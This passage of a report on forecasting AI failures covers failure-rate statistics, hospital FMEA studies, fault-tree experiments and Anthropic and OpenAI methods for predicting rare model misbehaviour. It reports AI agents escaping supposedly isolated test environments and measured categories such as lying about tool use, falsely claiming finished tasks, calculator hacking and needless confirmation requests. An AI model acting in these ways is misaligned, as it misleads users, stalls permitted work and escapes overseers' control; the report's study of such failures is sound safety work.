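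The rule also gives no bound on what an attacker can do, because attackers choose the inputs that work. Skilled red teaming can provide better evidence than a fixed set of requests. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If that team tries once to break a model and fails, the attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary requests would when the failure being tested for is rare. These percentages are invented, and in practice somebody would have to measure the real ones.

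If each use after release fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 3 failures per 1,000 emails, the shop has about an even chance of a failure within 231 emails and a 95 per cent chance within 1,000. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a million uses.

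Real failures often come in batches, for example when a wrong policy document affects every claim on the same day. If the average failure rate stays the same, batching makes the shop less likely to have any failure in a given period, but more likely to have many at once.

### How likely the next failure is to be new

The rule of three deals with how often a system fails, not with how many kinds of failure remain unseen. A log of past failures gives some information about the unseen kinds. Suppose the shop has sorted 200 logged failures of its refund agent into kinds, and 12 of them are the only examples of their kind. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be a new kind is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

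To see why this works, suppose we shuffle the log. The last failure will be new only if no other failure in the log is of the same kind. That is true of 12 of the 200 failures, so the chance that the last one is new is 12 in 200. The next failure to occur should have about the same chance of being new. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact version of this relationship, which holds on average over many possible logs.

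The 6 per cent applies to the next failure, not to the next email. If the agent fails on 1 email in 100, the shop should expect a new kind of failure about once in 1,700 emails. The shop can't tell from this estimate how many kinds remain or how serious they are.

The method assumes that failures are independent and that the mix of kinds stays the same, which may not be true once customers learn how the agent behaves. It also leaves out failures that nobody logs. For example, if customers who are overpaid never complain, those overpayments don't affect the estimate.

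The estimate also depends on how finely the shop sorts its failures. If the shop merged some of the narrow categories so that only three failures were alone in their category, the estimate would fall to 1.5 per cent, though the agent would be no safer.

With 200 failures, the estimate could also be quite far from the true figure by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical bound on the error that holds however common or rare each kind of failure is. For 200 failures, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 36 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 42 per cent. The error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing that it is within 5 points would take more than 10,000 logged failures.

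Other methods use different evidence. For example, capture-recapture uses the overlap between analysts' lists to estimate how many failures all of them missed, and extreme-value methods use the worst test results to estimate how likely rare failures are. These methods need their own assumptions, and none of them can show that a list is complete.

### What an incomplete list is good for

A list of failures can be useful even if it can't be shown to be complete, because a team can often guard against a failure without foreseeing its details. The refund grid's column for deliberate tricks covers fake photographs, even if nobody who drew the grid had image generators in mind. A team that therefore requires customers to return expensive items before it pays will stop many tricks it has never heard of.

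Some schemes include a category for surprises. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, divide a model's dangerous outputs into expected and unexpected ones. They suggest that preparing the data and training carefully can prevent many of the expected ones. For the unexpected ones, they rely more on detecting problems while the system runs, recovering from them and designing the rest of the system to stay safe. The "unexpected" category is useful because these measures, unlike a fix specific to each failure, do not depend on knowing the cause.

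Krentsel and colleagues recommend several safeguards of this kind, most of them long familiar in computer security. The refund agent could use four:

- **Limited permissions.** The agent can open only the sender's orders and can't change bank details, so no trick can make it do so.
- **A spending cap.** If the shop normally refunds £600 a day, the payment service could stop at £1,000 and alert the manager. A fake photograph, a hidden instruction and a software bug would all run into the same limit.
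- **A gradual release.** The agent first drafts decisions that a clerk checks, then serves a small group of customers. At 3 failures per 1,000 uses, the first 1,000 uses would produce about three failures instead of the 3,000 expected in a million.
- **A way back.** The manager can switch the agent off and return its work to the clerk.

These safeguards still require some foresight. The shop can cap its refunds because it knows that it could lose money, even if it doesn't know how. If nobody had considered privacy, the shop would have had no reason to restrict which orders the agent can open. STPA's practice of starting with losses is useful because a short list of unacceptable losses is easier to write than a list of everything that might cause them.

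Safeguards can fail too. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments that their evaluators had wrongly assumed were isolated, and reached other organisations' systems. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking outside connections and access to passwords would have contained the agents. The evaluators needed to check that the barrier worked, but not to predict what the agents would do.

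Some harms also can't be undone. The shop can ask for an overpaid refund back, and a cap limits its loss if the customer refuses. But it can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it, so it can't wait for the first failure of that kind to learn what it missed.

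## Controlled tests of how well people foresee failures

Researchers can measure some of what a list of possible failures leaves out, though nobody can show that a list is complete. They can give two teams the same system and compare the failures each one lists, check a team's list against recorded accidents, or remove part of a list and see whether anyone notices. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, but the best-known experiment is about why a car won't start.

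### Two teams, one drug process

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two groups of staff at two large teaching hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust. They invited 70 people, and 14 took part. Each group carried out its own FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin.

The groups largely agreed about how the hospitals used the drugs, and both divided the process into five main steps. Each group then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The groups also scored severity and difficulty of detection very differently, and would have told the hospitals to fix different things first.

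A study in Sri Lanka found more agreement. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, divided 13 pharmacists at one hospital into two teams to look for failures in dispensing medicines to outpatients. The paper's text reports 48 failures from one team and 42 from the other, and describes 69 of these 90 as common to both. That can't mean 69 different failures, because the shorter list has only 42 entries. The paper's table, which is easier to interpret, lists 42 different failures. Both teams found 24 of them, the first team alone found ten and the second team alone found eight. By that count the teams shared 57 per cent of their failures, compared with 20 per cent (17 of 83) in the English study.

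The Sri Lankan teams had more in common. Their members all worked in one pharmacy department and had been to the same safety workshop five months earlier. One researcher also ran every meeting of both teams and may have carried ideas between them. Their scores still differed. One team gave a risk priority number of 36, out of a possible 100, to writing the wrong dose or frequency on a label, and the other gave it 6. Twelve of the 13 pharmacists agreed afterwards that the results depend on the participants' experience.

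### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between the two English lists allows a rough capture-recapture estimate, a method biologists use to count animals. If a biologist marks 50 fish in a lake and later finds marks on a third of a new catch, the marked fish were probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

In the English hospitals, the second group's list contained 17 of the first group's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. Suppose the second group was just as good at finding the failures that the first group had missed. Its own 50 failures would then be 34 per cent of all the failures there were to find, which gives a total of:

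50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Between them the groups found 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17). On this estimate they missed another 64, so together they found 56 per cent of the total and each group alone found 34 per cent. This calculation is an illustration based on the study's figures, not one of its results. Because the groups had only 17 failures in common, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from about 100 to about 185.

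The estimate is probably too low because the groups did not think independently. Both consisted of staff from the same trust, so a failure that was obvious to one was likely to be obvious to the other, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Suppose there were 100 further failures that nobody who works on a hospital ward would think of. They would appear on neither list, so the formula would still give 147 when the true total was 247.

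The estimate could also err in the opposite direction, because somebody has to decide whether "dose too high" and "doctor miscalculates the dose" are the same failure. If a looser standard had produced 25 matches instead of 17, the estimate would fall to 100. The total is therefore too uncertain to use as a target, but the overlap still helps in judging whether a second team is worth adding. In England it clearly was, since the second group added 33 failures to the first group's 50.

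### Comparing the lists with reported incidents

Shebl and colleagues also compared the groups' findings with the trust's incident database. Staff had reported 22 relevant incidents involving the two drugs between January 2006 and January 2009. The groups had listed the type of failure behind 13 of them, or 59 per cent. Of the other nine, seven involved missed doses and two involved drug charts with the wrong route of administration.

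Neither group had listed omitted doses, the most common type of failure in the database. Staff at the groups' own trust had already reported these incidents, so listing them did not require forecasting. Capture-recapture cannot detect failures like these that both groups miss.

The result looks less bad when counted by kind of failure instead of by incident. Two more rows in the FMEA table, one for omitted doses and one for the wrong route, would have covered all nine. A list that omits only a few kinds of failure can still miss a large share of incidents if one of those kinds is common.

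Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, made a similar comparison for lung cancer radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. A facilitator drafted a list of 34 failures, and team members scored each one separately for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For 17 of the 34, at least one of the three scores varied between raters by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The team then agreed on final scores at a two-hour meeting, where it also removed two failures and added four.

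The team's list covered 25 of the 38 relevant incidents (66 per cent) that staff at the centre had reported in two years. Of the 13 it missed, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two others, staff did not take a required weekly image, and in another, nobody told the patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable, but the other 12 seem ordinary enough that somebody could have thought of them.

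The two studies give similar figures for coverage, 59 and 66 per cent. Both are shares of reported incidents, and *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* notes that underreporting often limits such databases. Failures that staff do not recognise as failures are likely to be missing from both the database and the list, which would make coverage look higher than it is.

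In most of the missed incidents, something that should have happened did not happen or happened late. A team that goes through a process step by step naturally asks how someone could do each step wrongly, but may forget to ask what happens if nobody does it. STPA includes a prompt for this, because its first type of unsafe control action is a command that is not given. Neither hospital study tested whether STPA would have caught these failures, but the prompt is easy to add to other methods. The refund grid has the same gap, since none of its 14 entries is an email that the agent never answers.

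### Cars that will not start

Gaps in a list would matter less if the people using it noticed and allowed for them. In 1978, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people do this, using a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. They found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out" (*Fault Trees*, 2012 reprint). They give the figures in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

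The full tree had six main branches, including battery, fuel system and ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and two saw trees with three of the main branches removed.

Students with the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems" and another 39.0 per cent under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. If the students whose tree lacked those three branches had noticed what was missing, they would have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 per cent there.

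| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

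The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, but Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people to what was missing from the tree. That seems a little harsh, because on the same shortened tree the mechanics accounted for 41 per cent of the missing share and the students for 16 per cent. However, the groups were small (only 13 mechanics saw the full tree), and the mechanics who saw the shortened tree still missed more than half of what had been left out.

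The experiment compares people's estimates only with each other, so it can show that the estimates are inconsistent, but not which are right. Mechanics who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 41 per cent of failures, while students blamed it for 26 per cent, and either group could be wrong about real cars.

A second study replicated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start from all causes combined. An incomplete list may therefore make a system seem safer, as well as hiding particular failures.

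Slovic and colleagues also give examples of experts overlooking failures. Several early DC-10 flights failed because the aircraft's designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. An analyst who treated the systems as independent would have expected to lose all five only after five separate failures. In both cases the designers knew about the parts but missed a connection between them.

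### Why the gaps go unnoticed

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations against each other. The first is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The second is ambiguity, where a cause from a missing branch may seem to fit under a remaining one. A corroded cable might count as a battery problem or a starting problem. The third is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Without a branch labelled "ignition", people may not think of ignition faults at all.

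Russo and Kolzow varied the fault tree's credibility by telling people different cover stories. They also observed separately how people generated causes and how they sorted them. Availability was the main problem, and ambiguity added to it when causes or categories were unclear. Trust in the tree explained none of the effect.

This suggests that warning people about gaps will not help much. The original instructions had already told the students that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility, but the students still did not think of enough examples of what was missing.

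*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a set of four experiments published in 2000, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they too failed to adjust fully for missing branches. This is consistent with the difference between the mechanics and the students.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) shows how an obvious remedy can backfire. When people named causes that belong under "all other problems" before estimating how common such problems are, those who named more causes gave the category a smaller share than those who named fewer. The people who named more found it hard to think of so many, and took the difficulty as a sign that other problems must be rare.

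This mistake was typical of people who knew relatively little about the subject. People who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled, so a longer list ought to make their estimates more realistic. Listing causes is therefore only a partial remedy, and it probably works best for experts. A team could also have one person list extra causes and another judge how much they matter. The second person would see the list without having felt how hard it was to write, though these experiments did not test that arrangement.

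### What this implies for taxonomies

Published frameworks typically leave out most of the subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository. If people read taxonomies as they read fault trees, a team using one of these frameworks will mostly not notice what is missing. An "other" column may not help, because an empty one might only mean that nothing prompted the team to fill it.

Gilmore and Rowbottom's team started from a list of 34 failures that someone else had drafted, and added only four. The draft may have been good, or it may have kept people from thinking of the delays and missed images that later appeared in the incident reports. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody listed failures without first seeing the draft.

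A team can avoid the problem by having each member list possible failures before opening the taxonomy. This takes perhaps half an hour, and members can still use the taxonomy to add to their lists afterwards. The team could also use a second taxonomy with different categories, since it may include some that the first lacks.

How a taxonomy divides its subject can also affect how important each part seems. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two, while adding detail to a branch had only a small effect. Siva Kumar and colleagues' 2019 scheme has nearly twice as many entries for attacks as for accidental failures. These counts reflect only how finely the scheme divides each group, but they might lead a reader to conclude that attacks are the bigger problem.

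Even an incomplete taxonomy may help a team find more failures than it would with no list, because it prompts the team to consider everything on it. The fault-tree experiments didn't test this. They measured how people estimate how much a list leaves out, not how many failures they find. The danger is in treating the list as a measure of how much risk there is.

### Language models as extra analysts

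A language model can write a list of possible failures in minutes, so it is an obvious candidate for the second team. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues tried this on the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web program that plans radiotherapy automatically. Human experts had already analysed the program twice, finding 68 possible failures in one type of treatment and then 290 in the wider process.

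The physicists and software developers on the new team each used a language model of their choice to look for failures that the earlier analyses had missed. The four models produced 190 suggestions in total. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant or not meaningful and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failures. It then scored these by consensus without looking at the models' scores. Three had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study.

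All three failures are missed checks, much like the omissions the hospital teams overlooked. In the highest-scoring one, staff skip a manual check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. In the second, everyone leaves the checking to someone else. In the third, nobody is assigned to check the outlines the program draws on the patient's scan. Two groups of users in South Africa considered such failures plausible but said their own procedures made them less likely.

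It is debatable whether the highest-scoring failure is new. The second human analysis had already included "necessary physics QA [quality assurance] not performed". Nair and colleagues count theirs separately because it comes from confusion over who is responsible, whereas the earlier one came from people trusting the program too much. A hospital might well use the same fix for both, such as refusing to release a treatment plan until a named person has signed it off.

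The study also had no group of people looking for new failures without a language model, and any second look tends to find some. In the English hospitals, the second group added 33 failures to a list of 50 with no help from software. Nair and colleagues show that language models can add useful entries to a long list, but not that they add more than another group of experts would in the same time.

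People can also discard good suggestions. One entry the team rejected as not meaningful was "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions". The junior researcher who kept quiet about the misuse of a face-swapping algorithm showed exactly this hesitation. The entry is vague, though, and the team had some reason to think nobody could act on it.

The models' own scores for the 79 failures were much higher than the team's, with an average risk priority number of 110 compared with 36. Most of the difference came from severity, which the models rated 7.3 on average and the team 4.1, and from difficulty of detection, which the models rated 5.4 and the team 2.8. The experts' scores may be more accurate, but the study did not compare either set with real incidents.

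Other tests have looked at how many of a model's suggestions are any good. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, summarises several of them:

- In a test of hazard analysis by Diemert and Weber, 64 per cent of the model's responses contained useful information.
- Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA.
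- Qi and colleagues tested four models on hazard and operability studies, a method from the chemical industry that looks at how a process could deviate from its design. Only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense.

Today's models are far stronger than ChatGPT-4, so its results are a poor guide to what a team would get now. The percentages also don't measure how many of the important failures a model finds. A model could miss the most important failure even if all ten of its scenarios make sense, while one that writes a hundred scenarios could cover every failure even if only thirty make sense.

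Models can do very well when the task has set answers. In *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), a language model with extra training for preliminary security risk analysis took 18 seconds to classify cases, and was more accurate than six of seven human experts. A general-purpose model did worse than the experts. Classifying a case that someone has already described is easier than thinking of it, so this result is better evidence of how well models classify risks than of how well they foresee them.

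### Who should write the first list

Siddique argues that the order of work matters. An engineer who starts from a model's list of hazards may adopt its categories and doubt any hazard missing from it. Siddique estimates that checking the list would take 60 to 70 per cent of the engineer's effort. Managers may also cut the time for the whole analysis because the first draft came so quickly.

Siddique multiplies these effects. If the first three each leave an engineer with 80 per cent of their ability to find new failures, together they leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. An engineer who would have found 60 per cent of the failures working alone then finds about 31 per cent, in addition to whatever the model finds. If the engineer works separately and combines their list with the model's at the end, they still find 60 per cent. The table assumes that the engineer is equally likely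 to find a failure whether or not the model found it.

| Share of failures the model finds | Engineer alone | Engineer starts from the model's list | Both work separately, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 84% |
| 30% | 60% | 52% | 72% |

The engineer would have done better alone than with the weaker model, but even a badly arranged collaboration with the stronger model improves the result. The outcome in this example depends on both how capable the tool is and how people use it, although Siddique says it depends only on how people use it.

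The 80 per cent figures are invented, and Siddique's argument is theoretical and does not include an experiment on safety engineers. Other work gives the argument some support. The fault-tree results show that a ready-made structure can narrow what people consider. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which using AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

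Siddique describes two ways of keeping the engineer's first list independent. The engineer and the model can work separately until a lead analyst combines their lists, or the engineer can write a full list and then ask the model what is missing. Neither takes much longer than starting with the model, so a team loses little by using one even if the theory is wrong. With the second method, the engineer may still lose confidence in entries that the model doesn't support.

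### From hospitals and garages to machine learning

Teams would probably disagree about machine learning failures too, because the disagreement does not depend on anything specific to medicine. Sulaman and colleagues' comparison of FMEA and STPA on a car's collision-avoidance system provides a rough check. Applied to their two lists, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of about 36 hazards (21 × 22 / 13), and the two analysts together found about 30. That is better coverage than in the English hospitals, but the system was smaller and each method had only one analyst.

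The effect of expertise is a reason to expect worse results in machine learning. Mechanics with 15 years of experience have seen many cars that wouldn't start, but hardly anyone has comparable experience of AI agents that issue refunds. An agent's designers may therefore have to rely on whatever comes to mind easily, as the students did.

Machine learning teams can also run a system thousands of times before any customer uses it and compare the failures with their list, whereas a hospital cannot give patients test doses to see what goes wrong. But the team has to look for omissions deliberately. If the refund agent never answers an email, there may be no trace of it in the agent's log, so the team would have to compare the log with the inbox.

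The hospital results apply most directly to the people around a model, such as a manager who stops reading the evening report or a clerk who assumes that the agent has already replied. They are much weaker evidence about the model's own behaviour, because a ward team that overlooks omitted doses has colleagues who already know about them, while there may be no colleague who knows that a new model can produce a particular strange output.

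The shop could test its own foresight in an afternoon by having the engineer and the manager each fill in a blank refund grid without talking to each other. If one lists 12 failures, the other lists ten and six are the same, the formula gives an estimated total of 20, of which they have found 16. If their lists are nearly identical, they may have found almost everything, or they may just think alike. They can find out more by giving a third blank grid to the clerk who answers the phone, who has probably heard complaints they haven't.

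## Predicting how often known failures will occur

Once a team has named a failure, it still has to estimate how often the failure will happen. In FMEA, experts estimate this by judgement, and their scores often differ widely. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which build language models, have tried to calculate the rates instead, and have checked their answers. The Anthropic researchers extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a small test, while the OpenAI researchers replayed old conversations using a model that the company had not yet released.

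### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a likely upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is the same whether the model nearly failed on many queries or on none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how close each query came to producing a failure.

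A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a particular bad behaviour. Suppose a shop sends its refund agent the same dishonest email 1,000 times, starting afresh each time, and the agent pays out once. The email's elicitation probability is about 0.1 per cent. A tester who sent it only once would almost certainly have seen a refusal and recorded a pass.

The quantity being forecast is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries that people will send. The highest probability so far tends to rise as people send more queries, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular pattern.

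### Why the forecast follows a straight line

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a forecast that multiplies it by ten for every tenfold increase in queries soon gives an impossible answer. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, and every score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

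The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value above x is:

S(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

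Here μ sets the position of the distribution and β its spread. When x is large, the term ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β) is very small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is then almost equal to ε. Taking the logarithm gives:

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

This describes the maximum of a batch of scores, but single scores behave the same way at the top of their range. The chance that a batch contains a very high score is roughly the batch size times the chance that a single score is that high, so moving from batches to single scores changes μ but not β.

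Among n queries, the highest score should be close to the value that a single query exceeds with probability 1/n. Setting S(x) = 1/n makes log S(x) equal to −log n, and rearranging gives:

−log(−log p) = μ + β log n

The highest score therefore follows a straight line when plotted against log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score estimates the highest score to expect from 1,000 queries. About one query in 100 reaches the tenth-highest score, so that score estimates the highest to expect from 100 queries.

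Suppose the top elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent at 100 queries and 1 per cent at 1,000. The score rises by 0.405 between them, and the forecast adds the same amount for each further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
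| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

Adding 0.405 to the score is the same as dividing −log p by 1.5, which gives a quick way to check the table. Starting from 4.61, −log p falls to 3.07 and then to 2.05.

For the shop, the last row means that among 100,000 emails there is probably one that gets a wrongful refund 13 per cent of the time. A customer who found that email's wording and sent it ten times would have about a 75 per cent chance of getting a refund at least once.

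The straight line is an assumption. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training. When they plotted real scores, many but not all of the lines were roughly straight at the top.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers measured how likely several versions of Anthropic's Claude were to give one particular harmful reply to each query. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could calculate this directly instead of waiting for a rare reply to appear. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other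 queries.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the 28 per cent of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a huge ratio between forecast and outcome made little practical difference, and the average gap between the two was under two percentage points.

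The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72 per cent of the time and missed by a factor of about 250 on average. Overestimating is usually safer than underestimating, though a developer who sees many false alarms may start to ignore them.

A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact reply understates the danger. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that no query in the larger set would be worse than the worst test query. In cases where no test query drew out the information more than half the time but one in the larger set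 did, the method predicted this 75 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence that the method could be useful, although the larger sets held at most 10,000 queries and came from the same source as the test queries.

The method also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries, each sent once, would produce a bad answer. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

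Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for more efficient ways to measure rare answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines more efficient estimates for each query with a forecast for untested queries. It gives the probability that at least one new query will exceed a chosen risk threshold, whereas Jones and colleagues give a single best guess at the highest value. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise estimates for individual rare events, which could serve as inputs to the extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the model itself so that its worst results are easier to forecast.

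### Replaying old conversations

The extrapolation needs a supply of queries that resemble real use. OpenAI has one in its records of what people have asked ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
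2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each known kind, and for any new kind worth tracking, and have a language model apply them. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

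The shop could do this by running the new model on 5,000 old emails. If the model approved an excluded claim in ten of its replies, the forecast would be 0.2 per cent. With only ten failures, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4 per cent.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to much, but not all, of ChatGPT's use.

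They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a problem will become more or less common with the new model. OpenAI already had a test for this, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories. Across three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Williams and colleagues found that replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven.

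That is a large difference, but three of the older test's six misses were about extremism. It had found no extremist replies from any of the models, so it could not show a change in either direction on that topic. Replay's advantage was smaller when the comparison included minor changes, with 20 of 27 correct against the older test's 16. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

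Testing a model on difficult messages can give a misleading forecast because the messages are ones an older model handled badly. A new model may do better on those and worse on ordinary requests no one thought to include. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the older test on difficult messages suggested that help with violent crime would increase. Replay suggested a decrease, and the real rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies.

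### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. That is far more accurate than FMEA's likelihood scores could be expected to be, but a developer could also, with very little effort, assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

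Replay did not beat that assumption overall. For GPT-5.4 it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and further away in nine. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
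| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast of how often this would occur was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

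Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of cases they later counted. If a forecast rate is p and the graders flag K of N real replies, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. Replay's average score was slightly worse than the no-change assumption's. Its losses on invented facts and its gains on lies about tools roughly cancelled out, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

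Replay was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison is of limited use, because a developer does not know before release which rates will change, and assuming no change will necessarily do badly in a group selected for having changed. Still, the no-change assumption can never predict an increase. The rate of lies about tools more than tripled, and replay would have given a clear and accurate warning of that increase.

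### What the researchers fixed in advance

A forecast is more convincing if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result. Williams and colleagues *preregistered* the GPT-5.4 study, recording their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules before looking at the outcomes. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were also made without knowledge of the results.

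The team then found two mistakes that had both favoured replay. One had weakened the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts, and the other had put the earlier rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting them changed the results considerably. The table gives p-values, the chance of a result at least as favourable to replay as the one observed if replay were no better than the alternative.

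| Forecasts | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after improvements | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April, with corrected comparisons | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that the last figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts are the closest to what a developer would have had when deciding whether to release the model, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. One comparison covered only 20 categories and the other only nine, so the significance tests could have missed a modest advantage.

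### Where the errors came from

A replay can mispredict failure rates because users' requests change or because the simulation does not behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The requests then matched those in real use, so any remaining gap between the predicted and actual rates had to come from the simulation.

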